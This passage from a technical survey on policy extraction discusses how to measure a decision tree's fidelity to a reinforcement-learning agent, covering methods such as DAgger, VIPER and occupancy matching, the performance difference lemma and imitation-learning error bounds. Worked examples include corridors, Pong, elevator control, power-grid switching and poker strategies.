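The training figure is lower than both fidelities because the pool still contains states that the first white box reached through its errors. With more rounds, the pool moves towards the states that later white boxes visit, provided those white boxes stop changing much between rounds. The early data stay in the pool, so *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) is right to describe the training distribution as gradually adapting to the learner's own behaviour.

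Bastani and colleagues' algorithm, VIPER, uses a variant of this loop. According to *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), VIPER also resamples the pooled data so that states where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward appear more often. This takes the training data still further from the distribution of states that any policy would visit. Bewley writes that VIPER optimises F_W, which is a fair description of its aim, but a tree's score on VIPER's training data is not its F_W. Measuring F_W requires running the finished tree again and querying the black box in the new states, and measuring F_B requires new recordings of the black box.

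The mixture also affects what the tree is good for. If 14% of the data is off-road, a tree with eight leaves may use two of them for getting back to the road, which the black box never has to do. Those leaves help if the tree will drive the car, but a reader who wants to understand how the black box drives would probably prefer that they cover driving on the road.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, show how easily the distributions get mixed up on paper. They extract a decision tree from an agent, trace the tests that lead to its action in a given state, and give these to a language model, which writes an explanation in plain English. They say that they fit the tree with DAgger, but the loss they write down is an average over states and actions drawn from the agent's own policy:

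π̂ = argmin_π E_{s*, a* ∼ π*}[L(s*, a*, π)]

Here π* is the agent's policy, π̂ the fitted tree and L the loss. This is the objective of behavioural cloning, which Ross and colleagues present as the traditional approach that DAgger improves on. But the next sentence of the 2025 paper says that the data combine states from the agent and from the tree. The paper also says it uses only observed states and actions. DAgger has to query the agent in states that only the tree has reached, and a recording can't supply the agent's actions in those states.

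The slip probably has little effect on their main results, because they tested the explanations directly: 29 participants predicted the agent's next action more accurately with the explanations than without them. But a reader who took the formula literally would build a different tree and expect the training score to be an estimate of F_B.

With several agents, even d_W is ambiguous, because the states that one agent encounters depend on what controls the others. One of Milani and colleagues' two algorithms collects data with a tree controlling one agent and the original networks controlling the rest, while the other uses trees for every agent. In one of their tasks, two defenders have to split up to cover two targets. A tree that is always partnered with a competent network will rarely encounter states in which its partner has left a target open. Its F_W could be high with that partner and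 much lower with another tree, so F_W should be reported along with what controlled the other agents.

### Comparing actions at the same clock time

One can also measure fidelity by starting both policies from the same state, letting each run on its own, and comparing their actions at each moment. Bewley criticises Nageshrao and co-workers for doing this in 2019. They fitted fuzzy rules to a black-box car-following controller, using states the controller visited, and then judged how similar the two policies' actions looked when plotted over time. Once the policies have drifted apart, such a plot compares actions taken in different states, so it can overstate or understate fidelity.

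Comparing the actions of two separate runs step by step can make nearly identical policies look completely different. Suppose a black box accelerates whenever the car is slow and coasts whenever it is fast, so it alternates between the two. The white box follows the same rule except on the start line, where it lets the car roll slowly forward. From then on it is one step behind, so over 100 steps the two never take the same action at the same time. Yet fidelity is 99% on both the states the black box visits (F_B) and those the white box visits (F_W), because the policies disagree only in the start state.

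The opposite error, in which the two policies look alike but would act differently in the same state, is more dangerous. Suppose the white box drifts off a straight road and then steers straight across a field, while the black box steers straight along the road. Their steering plots match except for a brief difference when the white box leaves the road, but the black box would have turned back at once if it had been in the field.

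Plots over time are good for other purposes. *Interpreting Data of Reinforcement Learning Agent Controller* (Nageshrao, Jales Costa and Filev, 2020), a patent application for a similar system at Ford, uses them to compare a trained controller with two older car-following formulas on how steadily each keeps the gap to the car in front and how smoothly it accelerates. Comparing ride quality this way doesn't require the controllers to be in the same state.

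Araballi and colleagues use dynamic time warping, a comparison that tolerates differences in timing better. It pairs the points of two recordings in order, allowing one point to match several in a row, and picks the pairing with the smallest total distance. In the example of the alternating cars, it would shift one recording by a step and measure almost no difference. Their recordings include states as well as actions, so the comparison would still distinguish a car in a field from one on the road. Over runs from ten shared starting states, the average distance from the original network was 1.05 for the 16 fuzzy rules and 1.32 for the tree. An ordinary small network, included as an unreadable benchmark, scored 0.55.

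This tests the white box while it is in control, which F_B does not. However, the distance has no natural scale, and warping discounts delays that may matter a great deal. A car that brakes half a second late may collide even though its path up to that point is almost the same as the original's.

### Comparing occupancy measures

A final option is to compare where the policies go and what they do there in a single step. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often each combination of state and action occurs when the policy is in control. Ho and Ermon define it as

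ρ_π(s, a) = π(a|s) · Σ_t γ^t · P(s_t = s | π)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and the sum adds up the discounted probabilities of being in s at each time step t, starting from zero. For the sensible corridor policy with γ = 0.9, the measure is 1 for going right on square 2, 0.9 for going right on square 3, and zero for everything else. Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding up gives 7.1, the policy's discounted return from the start. Policies with equal occupancy measures therefore always have equal returns.

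Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning trains a policy to match an expert's occupancy measure using only recordings of the expert. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the policy's state–action pairs from the expert's, while the policy learns by reinforcement to produce pairs that the discriminator can't tell from the expert's. With an ideal discriminator, this minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is zero only if they are identical. The full objective, as given in *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), also has a term that rewards randomness in the policy, but Ho and Ermon used it for only one task.

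Matching occupancy looks like a way to avoid choosing between F_B and F_W. Ho and Ermon cite a proof that only one policy can have a given occupancy measure, and one can recover it by division:

π(a|s) = ρ(s, a) / Σ_a′ ρ(s, a′)

A perfect match guarantees that F_B and F_W are both 100%, since the two policies then visit the same states and act alike in them. Bewley concludes that the white box would also be identical to the black box and score perfectly on every version of fidelity, but this doesn't follow, because the occupancy measure fixes a policy only on the states it visits. In any other state, the formula divides zero by zero. In the corridor, every policy that goes right on squares 2 and 3 has the same occupancy measure, including one that walks down the stairwell from square 1. A perfect match therefore guarantees nothing about F_interesting if the interesting states are ones the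 black box has so far avoided.

A small tree usually can't match the black box perfectly, and an imperfect match is much less informative. Bewley points out that when the class of readable policies is heavily restricted, moving closer to the black box's occupancy does not steadily improve either fidelity or value. The table compares three trees that each drive for 100 steps. The first is the drifting tree from before. The second never leaves the road but makes a harmless error, such as failing to signal, on 10% of steps. The third drives exactly like the black box until the last step, when it steers into a wall. Each step has equal weight, and the divergence is scaled to run from 0 to 1.

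| Tree | Divergence from the black box | F_B | F_W | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifts off the road | 0.22 | 99% | 63% | Leaves the road in 63% of runs |
| Forgets to signal | 0.10 | 90% | 90% | Always arrives |
| Hits the wall | 0.01 | 99% | 99% | Always crashes |

A search that moved down the table would improve the divergence at every step. Moving from the drifting tree to the one that fails to signal would lower F_B by nine points, and moving on to the last tree would cause a crash in every run.

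There are practical obstacles too. Ho and Ermon note that a finite recording contains no examples of most state–action pairs in a large environment, so a policy that matched it exactly would have to avoid all of those pairs merely because they weren't recorded. They use a smoother penalty to prevent this. Their method also adjusts a neural network's weights in small steps, which an ordinary decision tree doesn't allow, and it has to find good actions by trial and error because it can't query the expert. In policy extraction the black box can usually be queried, so DAgger is the more natural way to train. The discriminator may still be useful as a test after training. If a good classifier can't distinguish fresh recordings of the white box from those of the black box, the two policies probably behave similarly in the states they reach.

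## How much value does a disagreement cost?

Fidelity counts every disagreement equally, but some lose far more value than others. In the six-square corridor, going left instead of right loses 2 points on square 2 and 18 on square 1, where it sends the robot down the stairwell. If we weight each of the white box's disagreements by the value it loses and add them up, the total is exactly the difference between the black box's return and the white box's. A tree can therefore lose everything through a few disagreements, or almost nothing even when it disagrees on nearly every decision.

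### From disagreements to lost return

Suppose the white box is in control and reaches state s. The cost of its choice there is

V_B(s) − Q_B(s, π_W(s))

In the second term, the white box chooses the action in s and the black box chooses every later action. If the two policies agree in s, the terms are equal and no value is lost.

Now follow the white box through a run of T steps, with states s_1, s_2, … and rewards r_1, r_2, … The Q-value of an action is its expected reward plus the expected value of the next state, so the cost of step t is, on average,

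V_B(s_t) − r_t − V_B(s_{t+1})

When we add up these costs, V_B(s_2) appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, and so does the value of every later state. After the last step there is nothing left to earn, so the final value is zero. All that remains is V_B(s_1) minus the sum of the rewards. Averaged over many runs, V_B(s_1) is J(π_B) and the sum of the rewards is J(π_W), so

J(π_B) − J(π_W) = Σ_t E[V_B(s_t) − Q_B(s_t, π_W(s_t))]

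where s_t is the state that the white box reaches at step t. Bastani and colleagues prove this as the starting point for VIPER. Their J is a cost, so the left side has the opposite sign in their paper. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, use its common name, the performance difference lemma.

We can check it in the six-square corridor with the tree that goes left on squares 1 and 2 and right on square 3. The tree's two moves lose 2 and 18 points. The total is 20, which is the difference between the black box's return of 8 and the tree's return of −12.

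If every run has T decisions, the identity can also be written as

lost return = T × (1 − F_W) × average cost of a disagreement

F_W measures how often the white box disagrees with the black box when the white box is in control, but not the average value lost per disagreement. Two trees with the same F_W can therefore have very different returns.

The states have to be the white box's own. The black box visits squares 2 and 3, where the tree's choices cost 2 and 0 points, so a sum over those squares would miss the fall down the stairwell. We can use the black box's states only if we also swap the value functions:

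J(π_B) − J(π_W) = Σ_t E[Q_W(s_t, π_B(s_t)) − V_W(s_t)]

where s_t is now the state that the black box reaches, and Q_W and V_W are the Q-values and values under the white box. On square 2, going right and then letting the tree take over gives a return of 8, while letting the tree act from the start gives −12. The difference is 20 points, and on square 3 it is zero. The wrong turn on square 2 therefore costs 2 points if the black box takes over afterwards and 20 if the tree stays in control.

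This also limits what we can learn from the value lost at a single step. Suppose a black box can walk safely along the edge of a stairwell but a small decision tree can't. By the original formula, stepping onto the edge loses no value, because the black box would walk safely from there. The formula assigns the whole loss to the later step where the tree falls, although the better remedy may be to keep the tree away from the edge.

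### Disagreements that pay

A disagreement with an optimal black box cannot raise the return, because no action has a higher Q-value than the one the black box chose. Most black boxes are not optimal, though, so a disagreement can raise the return. Ringer and Tokic's LunarLander tree outscored its network by 84 points, so its disagreements must have added about 84 points per episode in total, apart from sampling error. The identity gives only this total, so some of the disagreements may still have been harmful.

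In practice the Q-values are usually estimates. An agent with a Q-network takes the action with the highest estimate, so the tree's action never has a higher estimate than the agent's, even where it is better. A more reliable method is to restart the simulator in the state where the policies disagree, once for each action, and let the black box finish the episode. This needs many rollouts for each state, because the difference in return between the two actions may be small compared with the variation between episodes.

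### One costly step in a corridor

Bastani and colleagues constructed an example in which the policy that disagrees more performs much better. One version is a corridor of 21 squares, numbered −10 to 10, in which the agent starts on square 0 and has 33 time steps. Taking an exit that leads down from square −9 earns 33 points, and reaching square 10 earns 32.5. Nothing else changes the score. The run ends once the agent collects a reward or walks off the left end.

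The best policy, called the oracle, goes left to square −9 and then down. Suppose the white box is a tree with a single leaf, so it must either always go left or always go right.

| | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on its own states (F_W) | 10 of 11 decisions | 1 of 11 decisions |
| Agreement on the oracle's states (F_B) | 9 of 10 decisions | 0 of 10 decisions |
| Costly step | Left on square −9 | Right on square 9 |
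| Cost of that step | 33 | 0.5 |
| Return | 0 | 32.5 |

The always-left policy matches the oracle as far as square −9 and then moves past the exit. Even the oracle could earn nothing from square −10, so that one disagreement loses all 33 points.

The always-right policy disagrees with the oracle on squares 0 to 9. On squares 0 to 8 this loses no points, because an oracle that took over on the next square would still have time to turn round and reach the exit. Moving from square 9 to square 10 removes that chance and leaves only 32.5 points, so it loses half a point. On square 10 the only available action is to go right, so the two policies agree.

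Bastani and colleagues give the disagreement rates as 1/T and 1 − 1/T, where T = 33 time steps. However, each run ends after 11 decisions, and the always-right policy disagrees on only ten of them. Correcting the count does not change their conclusion, because both versions of fidelity favour the policy that earns nothing.

### What a low disagreement rate guarantees

If we know only how often two policies disagree, we can bound the lost return by assuming that every disagreement lowers the return as much as possible. If the reward on each step lies between 0 and 1, a single decision can lower it by at most T points in a run of T steps.

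Behavioural cloning controls the disagreement rate ε on the black box's states, which is 1 − F_B. A run contains Tε such disagreements on average. By the version of the identity that uses the black box's states, each can cost up to T, because the white box stays in control afterwards. Therefore

lost return ≤ T²ε

This bound has the same form as the limit on the number of mistakes from Ross and colleagues, who note that some problems come close to that limit. With 100 steps and a disagreement rate of 1%, the bound is 100 points, which is everything the black box could have earned. The rate would have to be 0.01% to guarantee a loss of at most one point.

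DAgger aims for a low 1 − F_W instead. If ε is now that rate, the original identity applies, and the cost of each disagreement assumes that the black box takes over immediately. If u is the highest such cost,

lost return ≤ uTε

With 100 steps, a 1% disagreement rate and u = 2, the loss is at most 2 points. Ross and colleagues explain that u is small when the black box can recover quickly from the white box's mistakes. For example, a driver who can steer back onto the road within a few steps loses little from one bad turn.

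No policy can recover from some states. If the pole in cart-pole falls, all later reward is lost, so u can be nearly as large as T, which makes uTε nearly as large as T²ε. Bastani and colleagues call a state critical if taking the wrong action there forfeits all later reward.

A single critical state raises u for the whole problem, even if the white box chooses the right action there. In the 21-square corridor, u is 33. The always-left policy disagrees once, so its bound is 33 points, and it loses exactly that much. The always-right policy disagrees ten times, so its bound is 330 points, but it loses only half a point.

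Bastani and colleagues therefore weight each disagreement by the largest drop in value that an action could cause in that state, V_B(s) − min_a Q_B(s, a). They call DAgger with this weighted loss Q-DAgger. If ε_w is the weighted disagreement per step, the lost return is at most Tε_w plus a small remainder. A white-box policy that is accurate in critical states can have a small ε_w even if it often disagrees elsewhere.

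These guarantees are weaker for small trees than they look. For both DAgger and Q-DAgger, the bound includes the training error of the best available policy on the pooled training states, so the guarantee is poor if no small tree fits those states well. The number of rounds Q-DAgger requires also grows with T² and with the square of the highest weight. Leaving out constants and logarithms, that would be over a million rounds for the 21-square corridor. The proof requires a convex loss, which decision trees do not have, so Bastani and colleagues describe their tree-fitting procedure as a heuristic.

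### Does the length of a run still matter?

The T²ε bound long suggested that behavioural cloning was unsuitable for long tasks. Foster and colleagues showed that this depends on how one fits the copy and on whether the copy can represent the original. They studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, which chooses the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. If the original is deterministic and is one of the candidate policies, then with probability 1 − δ

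lost return ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the highest possible total reward, |Π| the number of candidate policies and n the number of recorded runs. The length of a run does not appear. With 1,000 candidates and 1,000 runs, the bound at 95% confidence is about 8.5% of R, whether a run lasts ten steps or ten thousand. If each step can earn a point, R itself grows with T, but the bound then grows in proportion to T rather than T².

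The proof considers whole runs instead of single steps. Two deterministic policies behave identically until they first disagree, so the probability that a run contains a disagreement is the same whichever policy is in control. The lost return is at most R times that probability. In the earlier example of the car that drifts off the road, F_B was 99% and F_W was 63% over 100 steps, but 63% of runs contain at least one disagreement whichever policy is driving.

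We can therefore measure fidelity from recordings of the black box as the share of runs without any disagreement, and this measure also holds when the white box drives. It is very strict, though, because the tree that fails to signal on 10% of steps would disagree with the black box at least once in almost every 100-step run, even though it always arrives.

Foster and colleagues also proved that querying the original on the copy's states, as DAgger does, cannot improve on their bound in general when each candidate applies the same rule at every time step. The result assumes that the original is one of the candidates, and in their experiments the copy had the same network architecture as the original. A tree with eight leaves usually cannot represent a neural network, however many recordings it learns from, so the result does not rule out an advantage for DAgger when the copy is such a tree.

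The length of the run matters again for such a tree. Foster and colleagues give a bound for ordinary cloning that includes a term proportional to R·T·ε when the best candidate still disagrees with the original at a rate ε, and they note that it is tight in general. With up to one point per step, R equals T, so the term is proportional to T²ε. Using a stricter measure of mismatch, they obtain a bound that does not depend on T, but that measure is infinite for a deterministic tree that disagrees with the original anywhere in the recordings.

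Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, confirmed that errors can grow with the length of the run when the copy cannot represent the original, as when a powerful teacher is distilled into a weaker student. For any method that adds up a separate loss for each step, including online methods such as DAgger, the copy's error can be larger than that of the best available copy by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the length of the run.

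If a tree has to make some mistakes, it matters which ones. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* that one can find out which mistakes are especially harmful only by interacting with the environment. For example, a recording of the black box driving past an open stairwell doesn't show what would happen if it fell in.

Foster and colleagues also constructed a two-step problem in which a method learns far faster if it is given the values of the actions the original agent could have taken, as well as the actions it chose. The values gave this advantage only when the learner could visit states itself, not when they were added to recordings of the original agent. Both results support VIPER's use of Q-values at states that the tree has reached.

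Noise in the original agent's actions is another reason to query it. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that must match an expert but observes a version of it that sometimes acts at random. In this setting, the number of recordings needed can grow exponentially with the length of the run, while the number of rounds of querying grows only polynomially. Many black boxes choose actions at random during training, but for extraction it is simpler to record the most probable action in each state.

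### When actions are continuous

All these bounds count disagreements, which makes little sense if an action is a steering angle or a motor force, because the size of errors then matters more than how often they occur.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a smooth, deterministic copy trained only on an expert's recordings can have an error in use that is exponentially larger, in the length of the run, than its error on the recordings. This can happen even in a stable system, where the effect of a disturbance dies away by itself, because the recordings may fit two different systems, and a correction that steadies one destabilises the other. If the system may be unstable, no method that learns from recordings alone avoids the exponential growth.

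Under their results, cloning can still work if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough over the possible states. In stable systems, more complicated policies, such as ones that plan several actions at once, can also avoid the problem. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) compares the growth rates. Over H steps, the error can grow as 2^H for a policy that chooses each action from the current state, while the bound grows as (k + 1)^(H/k) for one that commits to k actions at a time. Over 20 steps, these factors are about a million for single actions and 3,125 for groups of four.

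An ordinary decision tree is not smooth, because its action jumps wherever a test changes from true to false. The result for stable systems therefore doesn't cover trees, but this doesn't show that trees are safe. Being able to query the black box is a more useful advantage of policy extraction. A tree whose leaves hold fixed actions also introduces rounding error, because it can produce no more distinct actions than it has leaves. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) shows that in cloning, rounding error adds to the error from limited data, and recording more runs does not remove it.

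Such errors need not reduce the return much. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree with 9,757 nodes from a network that controlled the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, through continuous actions. The tree's return was 4,014 and the network's was 4,189, so the tree's return was only about 4% lower, even if it never reproduced the network's action exactly.

### How VIPER concentrates on costly states

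VIPER applies the weights from Q-DAgger to decision trees. It collects data and picks its final tree as DAgger does, but in each round it fits the tree as follows:

1. Compute the weight V_B(s) − min_a Q_B(s, a) for every state in the pool.
2. Draw a new training set from the pool, choosing each state with a probability proportional to its weight.
3. Fit a tree to that training set with CART, a standard tree-learning algorithm.

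Resampling makes it possible to use an ordinary tree learner, because a state that appears nine times in the training set counts nine times as much as one that appears once.

In the six-square corridor, the weight is 2 on square 2 and 18 on square 1. Suppose the pool contains 90 visits to square 2 and 10 to square 1. Resampling raises square 1's share of the data from 10% to half, because 10 × 18 equals 90 × 2. If a tree can get only one of the two squares right, choosing square 2 gives the lower training error before resampling, but either choice gives the same error afterwards.

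The weight depends on the worst action in a state, which may not be the one the tree would take. This is a problem in Bastani and colleagues' own 21-square corridor. Under their rules, an unavailable action, such as going down where there is no exit, ends the run with no points. The worst action therefore loses 33 points on every square from −9 to 9, so all these squares have the same weight. A one-leaf tree fitted to the oracle's run would still always go left, which matches nine of the ten decisions but scores no points.

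The proof that always going right is better uses the exact loss in value from the action the policy takes. Going right on square −9 loses nothing, because the oracle could turn back, while going left loses 33. VIPER replaces the exact loss with the worst-case loss, partly because this lets it use an ordinary classifier. A tree with one test could separate square −9 from the rest and follow the oracle perfectly, so the weakness matters mainly for trees too small for the task.

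The weights also require Q-values, which many black boxes do not provide. For a network that outputs only action probabilities, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability as the action's Q-value. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) uses the gap between the network's scores for its two most probable actions. Both substitutes measure how strongly the network favors one action, which can be high even when the choice hardly affects reward.

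For teams of agents, *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025) weights each state by the difference in value between the best and worst joint actions. States where the team gains a lot by coordinating get high weights, and all the agents' trees concentrate on the same states.

### The Pong comparison

Bastani and colleagues tested the weighting on the Atari version of Pong. The black box was a deep Q-network that scored 21 by winning every point of a match. The trees received the positions and movements of the ball and the paddle as numbers instead of the screen image. They ran VIPER for 80 rounds and recorded ten matches in each. For comparison, they extracted trees with DAgger, which treats all disagreements alike, and looked for the smallest tree that reached each score.

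| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

A score of 0 means that the tree wins as many points as it loses. VIPER needed about a quarter as many nodes as DAgger to reach that score, and about a tenth as many to reach a perfect one. With 127 nodes, DAgger's tree drew with its opponent, while VIPER's lost about half a point per match.

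According to Bastani and colleagues, the likely reason is that VIPER prioritises accuracy in critical states. This makes sense in Pong, where the paddle's exact movements matter far more just before the ball arrives than while it is travelling away. But the paper does not report fidelity for either set of trees, so we can't tell whether VIPER's smaller trees disagreed with the network more often or agreed with it as often using fewer nodes. Their small size made the trees easier to verify, though few people would find a tree with 769 nodes readable.

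In a larger test, the benefit depended on the task. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, used plain cloning, DAgger and Q-DAgger to produce about 40,000 readable policies and small networks from trained agents. Q-DAgger did best on Atari games in which the policies received the positions of objects, but only about 400 of the policies were for those games. On simulated robots, where Q-DAgger can't be used because its weights require a finite list of actions, DAgger did better than cloning. In both groups, the best method still fell short of the original agents on average.

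### Craven's elevators

Craven observed in 1996 that disagreements can cluster where the choice of action matters little. He applied Trepan to a network that Robert Crites and Andrew Barto had trained to control four elevators in a simulated ten-storey building. The network outperformed the best hand-designed control methods. Its inputs included which buttons people had pressed, how long ago, and where the other elevators were. Whenever an elevator approached a floor where it could stop, the network estimated one Q-value for stopping and another for continuing, and chose the action with the higher value. The aim was to keep the squares of the passengers' waiting times low, so one very long wait counted more than several short ones.

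Craven ran the network for 30 simulated hours with all passengers travelling down, and recorded 16,623 state–action pairs. He set aside a tenth for validation and let Trepan grow a tree of up to 31 inner nodes. The tree with the highest fidelity on the validation data had only four inner nodes. Each node could combine several conditions, for example requiring at least two out of three, and features appeared 14 times in the whole tree.

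He then recorded the network for another 30 hours under each of three traffic patterns and compared the tree's choices with the network's.

| Traffic | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| Down only | 89.4% |
| Down and up | 90.8% |
| Down, with twice as much up traffic | 91.9% |

The tree agreed with the network slightly more often under the two patterns Craven had not trained it on. All three figures are versions of F_B because the network was in control throughout.

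Craven also plotted the network's two Q-values for a random sample of states from the down-only test. In most of the states where the tree disagreed, the two values were nearly equal. Where the network estimated that one action was clearly better, the tree almost always chose it too. He suggested giving the tree a third output, "either", for states in which the choice hardly matters. Readers could then see which of the network's decisions are close calls, and the tree would no longer need extra nodes to reproduce them.

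Craven found something similar in a network that predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. A tree with five inner nodes matched the network's predictions of a rise or fall on only about 80% of test days. Yet over 216 days, the profit from simulated trading on the tree's predictions closely followed the profit from trading on the network's. Most of the network's predictions were near zero, and the tree mainly disagreed about small movements. The simulated trades did not affect the next day's exchange rate, so the tree and the network faced the same inputs, which made this a full test of the tree's value.

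Elevators are different, because a car that passes a floor leaves people waiting there. Craven tested the elevator tree only on states that the network had reached, without letting the tree control the elevators. The small gaps between Q-values suggest that each disagreement would lose little value if the network took over immediately afterwards. But the tree would disagree on about a tenth of its decisions, and small losses can add up. It might also cause crowding that the network avoids, and so reach states where a wrong choice loses more value. To find out, he would have had to run the tree in the same simulator and compare passengers' waiting times.

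## Which policy is the extraction supposed to match?

Fidelity and the loss from a disagreement both compare the white box with a target policy. In the examples so far, the target has been a finished black box that chooses one definite action in every state. Real agents may choose at random, treat several actions as equally good, rely on memory that a tree lacks, or still be learning. In each of these cases, evaluators have to decide what counts as a match before they can measure how well the policies match.

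### The agent's own policy or the best one

Of Zhou's two goals, understanding the agent requires matching its actual policy, while building a readable controller ideally requires matching the best policy, which is usually unknown. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (2026) describes an exception, a language-model service that can lower the quality of its answers when demand surges. Dynamic programming gives the best policy for a model of this service, but the result is a heatmap that practitioners would find hard to implement, so the researchers fit a decision tree to it. They judge the tree's action in each state by how much more it costs than the best action, and weight each state by how often it occurs in the solved model.

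A perfect copy of this target would also perform perfectly, so fidelity and performance conflict much less than usual. The weights can leave out states where mistakes are serious but which only an imperfect tree reaches. However, the researchers also run the tree in simulation, and those runs include such states.

Bewley notes that Zhou's dilemma disappears only if the black box is a "perfect and unique solution", but a task can have several perfect policies. In the open room, the dock is three squares east and two squares north of the robot. Suppose the black box goes north first and the white box goes east first. Both reach the dock in five moves, so their disagreements lose no value. On the black box's route, they disagree on the first two squares and agree on the other three, so F_B is 60%. On the white box's route, they disagree on the first three squares and agree on the other two,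 so F_W is 40%. Both policies are perfect, and the percentages are low only because we chose the black box's policy as the target.

### When the agent chooses at random

Many networks output a probability for each action and sample an action from those probabilities. If a network goes right with 60% probability and left with 40%, the extracted policy could be meant to match the whole distribution, the most likely action, or the action the network sampled. The table compares two copies in such a state. The last column shows the average difference between the copy's probabilities and the network's.

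| Copy | Matches the likeliest action | Matches a fresh draw | Distance from the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes right | 100% | 60% | 0.4 |
| Goes right 60% of the time | 60% | 52% | 0 |

The second copy behaves exactly like the network but scores lower on both measures of agreement. Two independent draws from the same distribution often differ (here they match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%), so comparing draws penalises a copy for being random in the same way as the original.

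In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained the extracted policies on actions sampled from the black box but tested them against its most likely action in each state. The black box was a network that chose among 219 actions to relieve overloaded power lines by switching connections in a simulated grid with 14 substations. Dmitruka and Freivalds recorded states in which at least one line was above 85% of its limit. For each state, they drew three actions from the network's distribution and stored each as a training example, so the same state could appear with three different labels. They used these examples to fit a decision tree with 100 leaves and a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 larger trees.

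| Model | Total nodes | Matches the likeliest action | Within the three likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 199 | 78.3% | 99.9% |
| Random forest | 190,628 | 63.3% | 93.8% |

The forest did worse even though it can represent far more complicated policies. Dmitruka and Freivalds think the contradictory labels are the likely reason, though they did not test this. Their explanation is plausible. If the network chooses one action 60% of the time and another 40%, the less likely action will be the majority in three draws 35% of the time, and a flexible model can learn many of these accidental majorities. A small tree has to pool many similar states in each leaf, and over 300 draws the less likely action would be the majority less than 0.1% of the time.

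The 99.9% score needs some caution because the network mostly used two actions, 147 (about 2,700 times in the data) and 67 (about 1,540 times). One leaf of the tree covers 89.6% of the samples and always picks action 147, while most of the smaller leaves pick action 67. If the network nearly always ranks these two actions among its top three, a tree can score close to 100% without distinguishing the states well. A useful baseline would be the score of a rule that always picks action 147.

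The choice of target also affects how we read the tree's performance. Over 100 test episodes of up to three weeks, the tree kept the grid running to the end in 59 and the network in only 37. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network sometimes sampled a poor action, whereas the tree always takes the same action in the same state. The network was still quite random at the end of training, with an entropy equal to that of an even choice among about four actions. The 78.3% was therefore measured against a policy that always takes the most likely action, while the network's 37 completed episodes came from a policy that samples its actions. Running the network with its most likely action in every state would separate the benefit of removing the randomness from any benefit of the tree itself.

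### When randomness is part of the strategy

Randomness left over from training is reasonable to remove, but in games with hidden information it can be essential. A poker player who bets only with strong hands gives them away. Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, fitted trees to the output of a commercial program that computes near-equilibrium strategies for two-player situations in no-limit Texas hold'em. In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Their target is the whole distribution over actions, and they measure two kinds of error at each decision:

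distance = (1/|A|) · Σ_a |π\*(a) − π̂(a)|

value gap = V\* − Σ_a π̂(a) · Q\*(a)

Here π\* is the equilibrium strategy, π̂ is the tree's strategy, and |A| is the number of actions. Q\*(a) is the value of action a if both players otherwise follow the equilibrium, and V\* is the value of the equilibrium mix.

The value gap alone would be a poor measure. If an equilibrium mixes two actions, they must have equal value, or the player would gain by choosing the better one more often. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium plays each option a third of the time. Always playing rock loses nothing against an opponent who plays the equilibrium, so the value gap is zero. But the distance is 4/9, and an opponent who notices the pattern can win every round.

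The trees of Wang and colleagues produce a mix of actions by dividing probability among the branches at each inner node, instead of sending everything down one. Each leaf names a single action, and the probability of an action is the total that reaches its leaves. The most readable version, which uses at most five inputs at each node, had a distance of 0.087 and a value gap of 0.44% of the pot. A tree without that limit had a distance of 0.031 and a value gap of 0.12%.

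Neither figure measures how much an adapting opponent could win, so Wang and colleagues calculated this exactly for two situations in the last betting round. A best-responding opponent would gain on average about 0.35% of the pot against trees limited to five inputs and about 0.14% against trees without that limit. They had trained the trees on the same two situations, so the results measure how well the trees compress a known strategy and may not carry over to new situations.

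They also gave language models rules derived from the tree and asked them to predict the strategy for other hands. One kind of rule listed the tests that the tree applies to a hand, and a fuller kind also contrasted the hand with a similar one that calls for a different strategy. The fuller rules reduced the distance from the equilibrium by 38.8% even among cases where both kinds led the models to predict the most likely action correctly, so a test that checked only that action would have missed the improvement.

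### Actions that are equally good

When two actions are equally good and no opponent can exploit the choice between them, the extracted policy should be free to take either. Labeling each state with a single action removes this freedom. The label may depend on a tiny difference between two probabilities, and a tree then needs extra nodes to reproduce distinctions that hardly matter. Craven suspected that this happened with his elevator network, which had near-equal Q-values.

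Soemers, Samothrakis and colleagues (2022), in *Extracting tactics learned from self-play in general games*, considered several labels for trees that rate moves in board games. Labelling the most likely move 1 and all others 0 gives a move that is almost as likely the same label as the worst move. The raw probability is also a poor label because it depends on how many moves are legal. The best of 40 similar moves might have a probability of 3%, less than a bad move in a position with only three legal moves. They therefore divide each move's probability by that of the most likely move, so probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5% become labels of 1, 0.9 and 0.1.

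Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, give each state a set of acceptable actions instead:

L(s) = {a : π(s, a) ≥ τ · max_a′ π(s, a′)}

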